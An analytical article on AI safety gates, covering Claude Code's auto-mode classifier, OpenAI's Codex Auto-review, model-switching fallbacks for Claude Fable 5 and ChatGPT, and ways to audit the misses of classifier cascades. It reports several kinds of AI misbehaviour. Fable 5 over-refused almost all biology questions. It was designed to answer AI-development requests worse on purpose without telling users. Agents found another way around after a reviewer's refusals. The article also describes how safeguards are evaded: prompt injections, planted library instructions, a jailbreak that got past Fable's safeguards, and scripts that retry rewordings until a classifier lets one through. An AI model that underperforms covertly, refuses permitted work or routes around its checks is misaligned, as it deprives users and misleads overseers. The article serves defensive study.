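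Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts that Claude Code collects itself. Claude Code checks whether there is any unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and whether the destination is public before an upload of code. The agent can't reword these facts, and they contain little text in which an outsider could plant an instruction.

### Comparisons with people and with Codex

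In August, when Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans, it published several comparisons. For the largest, it hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

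| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. Having testers check everything auto mode allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

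The experiment is good evidence about people who click through prompts, but weaker evidence about developers working on their own systems. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and the commands were obvious dangers, the kind auto mode handles best. The experiment didn't measure how well the testers or auto mode judge an obviously dangerous action when it's unclear whether it was authorised, and it didn't compare their false alarms.

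Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, which may explain part of the gap. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks every call by hand when working on production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more work that can go badly wrong. Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

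In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see whether the classifier would catch them. Apollo showed Anthropic some of the attacks that the classifier missed, and Anthropic strengthened it, mostly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

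The miss rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had seen one of the sets while making its changes, so the result on the unseen attacks is better evidence of a general improvement. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would normally do, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. Anthropic published these figures without a false-alarm rate for the strengthened version. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the methods and the questions the pilot left open, including what counts as authorisation when an agent works for hours or days. Neither company's account says who paid for the pilot.

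Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses a different kind of gate. It runs most actions in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment with no network access by default. Its "Auto-review" mode asks a separate model only about actions that would go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which approved 713 and refused 7. After the refusals, the agent found another way in four cases and asked the user in three. Auto-review therefore needs far fewer reviews, but it never examines damage that an agent does inside the sandbox.

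Anthropic hired the testing company Trajectory Labs to try prompt injections on both products. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that it had kept from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Agent | No approval gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

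The Claude result is mainly evidence about the agents rather than auto mode. If the average covers the same three models, 0.09% is two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to stop. The test is more informative about the Codex gate, which cut successful attacks by about 70%. In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer refused 99.3% of prompt-injection cases that involved running an attacker's code or sending data out. The difference may come from the attacks, the versions tested, or harmful actions that never reached the reviewer.

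The comparison also doesn't cover either company's complete product, because Trajectory Labs connected both agents to a browser with its own software and left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out. Despite the zero successes in 72 scenarios, attacks could still succeed in as many as 4% of similar new scenarios. Repeating each attack ten times doesn't lower that figure, because the repeats aren't different attacks. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that instructions planted in a software library's source code worked against both auto mode and Auto-review in their standard configurations.

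OpenAI's gate missed 9.7% of overeager actions in synthetic tests, while Anthropic's missed 17% of real ones. Invented cases may be easier than those that arise in real work, so these rates don't show that OpenAI's gate is better. Trębacz and colleagues say their reviewer doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or stay inside the sandbox.

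### When to replace the person

Auto mode is an improvement for anyone who would otherwise turn off the prompts or approve them without reading. Its gate misses 17% of overeager actions, but the testers missed a far larger share of commands that were easier to judge. The advantage is probably largest in long sessions, since auto mode's block rate didn't fall as the prompts added up.

A careful developer can do better than the classifier on a small number of important decisions. Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems by hand, and calls auto mode arguably a step backwards for people who already check every action carefully. A developer who asked for a clean-up knows whether they meant to include the branches on the server, while the classifier has to infer this from a four-word request. Neither the classifier nor a developer who approves an unfamiliar script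 without opening it can see what the script will do.

It makes sense to let the classifier handle routine commands and to ask the person about the few actions where their intention matters most. People seem to pay more attention to such questions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, although some of the rejected plans were surely poor rather than unsafe. One manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

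Claude Code's "ask" rules can enforce this, but they match a command's text, not what the command does. A rule for commands that start with "git push" will miss a push with an option between "git" and "push". For actions that must always have a person's approval, the team needs a hook, which is a small program that inspects the whole command before it runs.

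## Deciding what happens when the gate fires or breaks

A coding agent can ask its user about a few risky commands, but a chat service that screens millions of messages can't have a person read every one it flags. It needs an automatic fallback for flagged messages and a default for when the gate isn't working. Most people affected by either will have asked for something harmless, so a builder has to consider how much the fallback hinders them as well as what it denies an attacker.

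### What each fallback costs

Suppose a misuse gate flags 1,000 requests a day and 10 of them are harmful. If the service refuses them all, 990 people with harmless requests get no answer. If it sends them to a weaker model that handles nine in ten harmless requests as well as the strong one, about 99 people get a worse answer, but the 10 harmful requests get whatever help the weaker model can give and doesn't refuse. If staff spend five minutes reviewing each request, the service pays for 83 hours of work a day while people wait. A slower, more careful model could answer everyone, but this helps only in cases where better answers are also safer.

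| Fallback | Cost of a false alarm | What can go wrong after a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | A worse answer | The weaker model can do the harm too, or refuses less often |
| Stronger, more careful model | A slower and more expensive answer | An attacker who talks the model round gets more capable help |
| Refusal | No answer | The user rewords the request and tries again |
| A person | A delay, staff time and some loss of privacy | The person approves without reading |

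One product can use several of these. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes the current arrangement for Claude Opus 5.5. Higher-risk requests about attacking computer systems go to Opus 4.8, and risky biology requests go to Opus 5. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning outright. Users can also turn off automatic switching. If a request would then have gone to another model, the conversation pauses until they edit the request or choose a weaker model themselves. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra falls back to a person for a different problem. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, if monitoring suggests that an agent has misread its instructions, the system may pause the conversation so that the user can decide what to do.

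A false alarm can affect more than one answer. After a switch, Claude stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back, and changing back may set off the classifier again because the flagged message is still there. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so text the user didn't type can trigger a switch.

### Claude Fable 5 from June to August 2026

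Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted organisations. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. An outside bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first attempt.

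The 5% figure is an average over all users, including the many who never ask about the restricted subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. In practice, a biologist using Fable 5 mostly got answers from Opus 4.8. A team that publishes a fallback rate should break it down by subject or type of user.

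Anthropic had chosen this strictness. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the cybersecurity classifiers blocked harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a band of probably harmless ones, which Anthropic calls a *safety margin*. Fable's margin was much wider than any earlier Claude model's. A wide margin catches more of the harmful requests that look nearly innocent. It also limits the damage from a weak jailbreak, which may get only the harmless requests in the margin past the classifiers.

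The block covered almost all of biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch made the system switch to the weaker model. The same question soon got a normal answer. Anthropic said it made the block this broad because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone else.

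A fourth safeguard caused more anger, although Anthropic expected it to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. It covered requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable would have answered these requests deliberately less well, without telling the user. Researchers who often supported the company's safety work joined the protests. By the end of the next day, Anthropic had apologised and dropped the secrecy. The changelog of its *System Card* (2026) records the replacement, a visible fallback to an Opus model. The company warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

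On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

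Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more of programmers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic lists among the activities its classifiers are not meant to block. The benefit is less clear, because in Anthropic's tests Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, down to the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Sending such a request to Opus 4.8 therefore keeps little from an attacker unless Opus 4.8 also refuses it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding the bypass minor, but if its comparison is right, the new classifier mainly closed a loophole that had worried the government.

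The largest correction came on 7 August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing after the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly stay with Fable. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5, so professional biologists benefited much less than patients and students.

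The 85% figure measures the drop in all fallbacks, whether or not they were mistakes, so loosening the threshold alone could have produced the same drop. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and risky research requests. A team making a similar change should report the miss rate before and after the change on the same set of harmful requests.

### What switching does to benchmarks and trust

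A fallback can make a benchmark score reflect two models instead of one. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% with the fallback on, which ranked it second, and at 55.56% with each refusal counted as a failure, which ranked it 94th. The difference implies that the fallback model, Opus 4.8, supplied about 38 of the 93 points, or two fifths of the correct answers credited to Fable.

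Both scores are correct, but they measure different things. The higher one measures what a customer gets with the fallback on, and the lower one what a customer gets without it. Neither measures how well Fable itself would answer all the questions. No outside tester could measure that, because Anthropic had not made Mythos 5 public. Scoring only the questions that Fable answered doesn't solve this, because the classifiers remove whole subjects and the remaining questions may be easier or harder than those removed.

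Overall averages hide the problem. On Vals AI's main index, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in its index, most of them science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards affected about 35% of tasks, sometimes partway through. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. An operator can spare testers this search by naming the model in every response and publishing the fallback rate beside every score.

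Hidden degradation would have made even that search impossible. If a researcher gets a poor answer about training a model, the cause might be the model's limits, a badly worded question or a deliberate handicap, and the researcher can't tell which from the answer. Everyone who works on the subject then has to doubt every weak answer, including the great majority that the safeguard never touched. A measure that affected 3 requests in 10,000 could therefore damage trust among far more users than the ones who made those requests.

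### What a visible switch tells an attacker

A notice also helps someone trying to get past the gate, because they can see whether each attempt worked. If one rewording in 50 escapes the classifier, a simple script can keep sending versions until one comes back without a notice, which takes 50 tries on average. For a blocked request, the Claude API also returns the category of the refusal, so an attacker knows which classifier to work on.

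Without a notice, the attacker has to work out whether the strong model wrote the answer and did its best. Judging this from the answer alone may take expertise if the question is about a weapon or a complex piece of software. But attackers can also mix in questions that only the stronger model answers correctly, or compare response times and writing style between models. Honest users have little reason to run such checks, so secrecy probably misleads them more reliably than it misleads a determined attacker.

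An operator can keep the notice and make repeated attempts harder instead. Anthropic stores all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that stretch over many requests. For Opus 5 and 5.5, it also charges for some requests that its classifiers stop before any output, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. The charge alone won't deter one person, but it matters more to someone sending millions of prompts. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 50 refused prompts of 1,000 tokens each would cost 50 cents under such a rule. Charging for refused requests also makes harmless users pay for false alarms, so Anthropic does it only in the categories where its false-alarm rates are lowest.

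### When the gate itself stops working

When a gate crashes, responds too slowly or loses its connection, the software around it has to either allow requests (*failing open*) or block them (*failing closed*). Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and loses its misuse gate for an hour. About 42,000 requests arrive in that hour, about 4 of them harmful. If the service fails open, those 4 reach the strong model unchecked, and more will follow if attackers notice. If it fails closed by refusing, all 42,000 requests go unanswered. It can also fail closed by sending every request to a weaker model for the hour, which disrupts users much less, so failing closed is more practical for a team that already has a safe weaker fallback.

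Failing open also gives attackers a reason to break the gate, for example by flooding it with requests until it times out. Blocking requests during an outage is therefore the safer default for a misuse gate that guards against severe harm, even though this will almost always affect harmless users most.

When a cost router fails, the choice is between a larger bill and worse answers, because there are no dangerous requests to hold back. If the router normally sends 20% of questions to a model that costs 50 times as much as the small one, sending everything there during an outage multiplies the bill by about 4.6. Sending everything to the small model saves money, but the switch is easy to overlook because nobody gets an error message.

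The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 is the best-known example of the second outcome. OpenAI offered several models under one name, with a router that chose between a fast model and slower ones that reason before they answer. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that this router, the "autoswitcher", was down for part of a day and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. Some questions that needed a reasoning model didn't reach one. Users posted GPT-5's mistakes in simple maths and geography, and many took them as evidence about GPT-5 as a whole.

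The complaints had other causes besides the outage. The fast model was a smaller advance than the reasoning models, and some users missed the older GPT-4o. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, found that people also resented losing control over which model they used, and some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and added manual "Fast" and "Thinking" settings beside the automatic one. Altman also promised to change the router's threshold for choosing between models and to make the interface show more clearly which model was answering.

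### Why OpenAI withdrew the router from free users

When the router worked, it led more people to use ChatGPT's reasoning models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gives figures that Altman published soon after the launch. Use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Few people had been choosing these models by hand, so the router gave many users better answers to hard questions than they would have got by choosing a model themselves.

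Automatic switching to reasoning models made ChatGPT users wait, sometimes for minutes, and increased OpenAI's computing costs. In December 2025 the company removed it for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. A source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. OpenAI said it made the change because these users preferred the ordinary chat experience. Either way, a calculation that counted only accuracy and computing costs would have missed the problem, so the rule for when to escalate also has to account for the user's time.

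OpenAI has since given more of the decision to users on its paid plans too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) describes an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol that lets one model give Plus and Pro subscribers both quick answers and long reasoning. Subscribers set the effort with a slider, and free users press a "Think" button for a harder question. OpenAI wanted higher effort to feel like the same model taking more time, without a change of tone. Using one model removes the sudden shifts between models that users had disliked, but people who don't realise a question is hard may again get the quick answer.

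### Sending people in distress to a more careful model

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced a different use for the router. Conversations with signs of acute distress would soon go to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI had found in tests that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. It was testing this routing by the end of the month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the router decided message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

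Turley made his statement in response to strong objections from users who valued GPT-4o. Secrecy is less useful here than in misuse screening, because a person in distress usually isn't trying to defeat the gate. But a prominent notice in the middle of a painful conversation might feel like a rejection. Announcing the policy in advance and labelling the answer discreetly would largely avoid both problems.

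OpenAI changed the destination within weeks. According to the 3 October entry in its *Model Release Notes*, the company had retrained its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, which now handled these conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. Conversations that would have gone from a fast model to a reasoning model went to GPT-5 Instant instead, which replied sooner.

Routing distressed users is difficult because distress is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Per million messages, a detector that caught 90% of these and raised false alarms on 1% of the rest would flag 450 correctly and almost 10,000 wrongly. Refusing every flagged message would be unacceptable, but if a capable model answers them carefully, most of the people wrongly flagged lose very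 little.

The 50 messages that such a detector missed would still go to the ordinary model. Improving that model also protects the people who sent them, because its training applies to every message, flagged or not. In OpenAI's automated tests on difficult mental health conversations, the retrained GPT-5 behaved as intended 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version. Clinicians compared it with an older model, GPT-4o, and found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable answers. They agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of the answers, so neither result is precise.

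When OpenAI withdrew the router from free and Go users that December, it also withdrew the distress routing. The company said its newer default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, did better on safety tests. It then worked on dangers that can't be detected by checking a single message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry relevant warning signs from one conversation to later ones. With these notes, safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm tests that spanned several conversations. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so this could be a rise from 40% to 56% or from 70% to 97%.

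OpenAI says that on Plus and Pro plans, the Instant setting no longer switches to a higher thinking level for complex requests, but ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety.

### Whether the danger lies in ability or judgement

Anthropic sent risky conversations to a weaker model and OpenAI sent them to a stronger one, and both had good reasons. Designing a dangerous virus takes knowledge and skill that few people or models have, so a weaker model is less able to help someone do it, even if it misjudges their intentions. When someone believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, the danger is that the model will agree with the delusion or miss how frightened the person is. Avoiding those mistakes takes no rare knowledge, and a weaker model may well be more likely to make them.

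The fallback model has to be weaker at the particular harm the gate is meant to prevent. Opus 5 is the fallback for Opus 5.5 on risky biology questions, but Opus 5 has its own gate for offensive cybersecurity, where it falls back to Opus 4.8. The right fallback can also change as other models improve. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks measures what an attacker gains over the tools already available, so revealing a now-famous software flaw would have been rated serious before anyone knew of it but scores nothing today. By the same reasoning, once every public model can do a task, sending the request to a weaker one no longer protects anyone.

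A weaker model used as a fallback must also refuse at least as reliably as the strong one when the harm is within the weaker model's ability. Mixtral and Mistral 7B did not do so in the router tests. Before choosing a fallback, a team can run it on requests that the gate has flagged and have experts grade the answers. The experts should judge how much real help the fallback gave on harmful requests, and how much the user lost by getting the fallback's answer on false alarms. Clinicians should grade the answers in conversations about distress, preferably with more than one grading each answer.

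Some requests set off two gates that would send them to different models. For example, a person who has written about wanting to die may ask which common medicines are dangerous together. A biology gate could treat this as toxicology and send it to a weaker model, while a distress gate would send it to a more careful one. The weaker model can probably answer the question too, so using it would withhold nothing and might lose the judgement that the conversation needs. The distress gate should take priority here, and the model it selects should decline to give the dangerous details and keep talking to the person. A service with both gates has to set this priority in advance, or the choice of model will depend on which classifier runs first.

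## Checking a running cascade for missed cases

The operator of a running cascade can see the first stage's false alarms but not its misses. In the million-request example, the second stage checks the 100,085 flagged requests and clears nearly all of them, but nobody checks the other 899,915, including 5 harmful ones. If the operator raises the first stage's threshold, the bill, the false alarms and the complaints all fall, and the extra misses don't appear in the system's records.

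### Why the records overstate the catch rate

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this difficulty using bail as an example. A court finds out whether released defendants fail to appear, but it can't find out whether jailed defendants would have. In a cascade, the gate's decisions likewise determine which requests get labeled.

Medical researchers call a similar problem *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal for 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the people who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

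Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that applies the cancer rate among the biopsied people in each group to the whole group. Two thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, which suggests about 67 cancers among all 100 people with abnormal scans. One in eight biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, which suggests 50 cancers among all 400 people with normal scans. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

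The correction assumes that doctors chose whom to biopsy based only on the scan result. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that the figures are biased if doctors also used other information. If they biopsied the 40 people with normal scans because of their symptoms, cancer is probably rarer among the other 360, so the correction overstates how many cancers the scan missed.

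An operator that reviews cleared requests only after complaints has the same problem. Its estimate of missed cases can be too high, but it can also be too low, because someone who got help with an attack has no reason to complain. Choosing cleared requests at random makes the assumption true. If nobody reviews any cleared requests, the operator has no sample from which to estimate how many cases were missed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections often fail on selective labels even when the decision-makers used no hidden information.

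### What a random audit can find

Suppose the operator picks 10,000 of the 899,915 cleared requests at random and has experts label them. On average the sample contains 0.06 of the 5 harmful requests, so about 95% of such audits find none. *Missing data as data* gives a "rule of three": if an event doesn't occur in n cases, its rate is between 0 and 3/n with 95% confidence. Here the upper limit is 0.03%, or about 270 harmful requests among those cleared. Since the first stage caught 95, an audit that finds nothing is consistent with a catch rate as low as 26%.

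Finding one harmful request in the sample would lower the estimated catch rate from 100% to 51%, although the true rate is 95%, because that request would represent about 90 among all the cleared requests. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their example, where a second missed cancer lowers the corrected catch rate from 87% to 77%.

The audit is also poor at detecting a complete failure. If the gate broke and cleared all million requests, including the 100 harmful ones, a random sample of 10,000 would contain no harmful requests 37% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the original 5 harmful requests, the operator would have to check about 405,000 requests, or 45% of those the working gate cleared.

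Pooling audits over time gives a tighter upper bound on the number of missed cases. If the million requests are one day's traffic, 30 daily audits cover 300,000 requests, and finding no missed cases in them would put the upper bound at about 9 a day. But the pooled figure is an average over the month, so a new kind of attack that began last week could go unnoticed.

Random audits work much better for a cost cascade, because wrong answers are common. If 5% of the drafts the shop sends to customers are wrong, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 of them, which is enough to estimate that the error rate is between roughly 4% and 6.5%.

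Using the second stage as the auditor would add 300,000 units of compute to the total of 4.0 million. It flags 1% of harmless requests, so it would raise about 100 false alarms in the sample for people to check. It would also miss any harmful request that both stages misjudge as harmless. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of what it flags does not break the rule (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

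### Sampling by score

An audit finds more misses if it concentrates on cleared requests that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 4 of the 5 missed requests are among the 50,000 highest-scoring cleared ones. If the operator checks 8,000 of those 50,000 and 2,000 of the remaining 849,915, the chance of finding at least one miss is about 50%, compared with about 5% if the operator checks 10,000 chosen at random from all cleared requests.

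The operator then has to weight each result by how many requests it represents. A harmful request found in the high-scoring group counts as 6.25, because the audit covered 8,000 of that group's 50,000 requests. One found in the other group counts as 425. Without these weights, the operator would greatly overestimate how common misses are.

Dobi and colleagues describe a system of this kind that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. It measures how often users see content that breaks the site's rules, and picks items to label with a probability based on their number of views and a risk score. In three policy areas, using the score raised the share of violations among the labelled items by 6 to 11.4 times. Every item has some chance of being picked, even with a very low score or no score.

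Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate worse. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the score unchanged gave a margin of error 46% smaller than ignoring it. Raising the score to the fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as using it unchanged, because a few rarely chosen items then carried very large weights. When the researchers made the score much less accurate, the estimate stayed correct on average, but its margin of error grew by 63%.

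The example has the same weakness. The fifth missed request has a low score, and the audit has about a 0.2% chance of picking it. If the 2,000 low-scoring requests in the sample are all harmless, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1,275 misses in that group, compared with 270 from the plain random audit. GuardChain's classifier gave unfamiliar attacks scores near zero, so sampling by score would have focused mostly on the wrong requests. A team can guard against this by keeping a fixed share of the audit fully random. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) describes a way to adjust the sampling as labels come in, intended for cases as rare as one in a million.

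### Planting test cases

A team can instead send its own harmful requests through the live gate and count how many the gate clears. If the gate clears 15 of 300, its miss rate on requests like these is 5%, with a 95% range of roughly 3% to 8%. This is far more precise than any estimate from the audit of 10,000, but it applies only to the kinds of request the team thought to plant.

Planted cases can also be too easy to recognise. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) studied gates that screen web traffic for attacks. In one public collection it used, every attack came in the same kind of request, so a classifier could separate attacks from harmless traffic perfectly without reading the attack text. When the researchers moved each attack into a real recorded request, the same classifier did no better than guessing.

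The remedy is to pair each planted case with a harmless twin. The researchers took 62 requests that exploit recent software flaws and replaced the attack in each with an ordinary value, such as a search term. A model trained partly on older exploits flagged all 62 originals, but it also flagged 89% of the twins, because it had learned to recognize the look of security scanner requests rather than the attacks themselves. A team that planted only the originals would have concluded that the gate was nearly perfect.

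Some gates also give different answers to the same request. Kisielewicz and colleagues searched for rewordings to get attacks past Jev, a commercial model, and succeeded for 43% of the attacks. When they sent the successful versions again, Jev flagged them in 60% of its answers. Testers therefore have to send a planted case through such a gate several times.

### What happens on unfamiliar traffic

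A gate that does well on audits and planted cases can still fail when its traffic changes. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) tested this in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, using a small image classifier that passed a picture to a larger one whenever its confidence was below 0.7. On clean pictures in ten categories, the cascade was right 92.2% of the time, compared with 94.1% for the large model alone. When the researchers damaged the pictures and kept the same threshold, the cascade failed in three ways.

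When noise was added to the pictures, the large model was still more accurate than the small one (84% against 67% at the mildest noise level), but the small model became worse at choosing which pictures to hand over. The score for these choices, on which 1 is ideal and 0 is random, fell from 0.69 to 0.35. The researchers estimate that better choices would have let the large model recover about 19 percentage points of accuracy.

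On a harder task with 100 categories, severe noise cut both models' accuracy to below 10%, so sending more pictures to the strong model would have used more compute without helping.

The third failure is the easiest to overlook. When the pictures deteriorated gradually over 30 frames, the cascade escalated fewer of them. On the ten-category task, the escalation rate fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%, and accuracy fell from 92.2% to between 80% and 85%. The answers also changed less from one frame to the next. An operator would have seen a smaller bill and steadier output while the cascade got worse. These were small image models, so the size of the effects may not carry over to language models. But Shaikh's simulated failures also lowered the escalation rate when more escalation was needed.

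Kisielewicz and colleagues tested gates on unfamiliar attacks. They used recorded web requests as harmless traffic and seven families of attack, and trained and tuned each gate without any examples from one of the families. Each gate could escalate 5% of harmless traffic. The largest losses were on *path traversal*, in which an attacker uses sequences such as "../" to reach files outside the folder the website is meant to expose.

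| Gate trained on known attacks | Path traversal escalated when the gate had trained on it | When it had not |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a small language model | 99.8% | 55.4% |
| Laya, a small decision model | 99.3% | 31.1% |
| Classifier based on short character sequences | 97.3% | 2.1% |

The gates were also confident in these mistakes. Across ten training runs on the same data, ModernBERT gave 37% to 60% of the unfamiliar traversal attacks less than a 5% chance of being attacks, and it escalated between 50% and 81% of the traversal attacks. Every run escalated at least 98.4% of the familiar attacks, so a test on familiar attacks couldn't have identified the worst run.

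The losses depended heavily on the family. ModernBERT escalated 98% of unfamiliar cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page, and 98% of attacks that try to run commands on the server. Two commercial decision models, Jev and Cloudflare's Clef, escalated at least 97.6% of every family, though the researchers hadn't trained them. Their makers don't disclose the training data, which may include these well-known attacks. But Jev also flagged all 9 exploits in the study that became public after Jev's release.

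Jev costs about $93,000 a year for a service with ten million requests a day, so an operator might put a cheaper first stage in front of it. The researchers tested first stages that ranked traffic by how suspicious it looked and forwarded only the top 20% to Jev. The table shows how many attacks reached the final reviewer after going through both the first stage and Jev.

| First stage | Unfamiliar path traversal | Recent exploits |
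|---|---|---|
| None, Jev reads everything | 99% | 98% |
| List of known attack patterns | 97% | 73% |
| ModernBERT | 79% | not reported |
| Character-sequence classifier | 19% | not reported |

When the character-sequence classifier ran first, Jev never received most of the traversal attacks it would have caught. The pattern list, which needs no training on attacks, did much better on traversal but missed a quarter of the recent exploits. It did worst on attempts to bypass a login, which often look like ordinary use, and only 29% of those reached the reviewer.

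Using the pattern list would cut the yearly bill for Jev to about $19,000. The loss in detection may be smaller than the table suggests. Jev also flagged 37% of the harmless twins, so part of its 98% detection rate comes from how the requests look rather than from the attacks in them. An operator can measure the loss by running the same planted attacks and twins with and without the pattern list.

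### Retraining a gate on its own decisions

Teams often retrain a gate on recent traffic to keep up with such changes, but the labels on that traffic depend on the gate's earlier decisions. If the team treats every cleared request as harmless, the 5 missed requests enter the training data labeled harmless, and the new gate learns to clear similar requests with more confidence. The next round of retraining then adds more mislabeled requests.

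Routers can reinforce their own mistakes in the same way. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses the term *bandit feedback* for learning only from the chosen model's results. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler sees the payout only of the machine they played. Suppose model A answers 60% of tax questions correctly and model B answers 80%. In an early trial, B gets only 2 of 5 right; the chance of a score that low is about 6%. The router estimates B's accuracy at 40% and sends all tax questions to A. It gets no more results from B, so its estimate stays at 40%.

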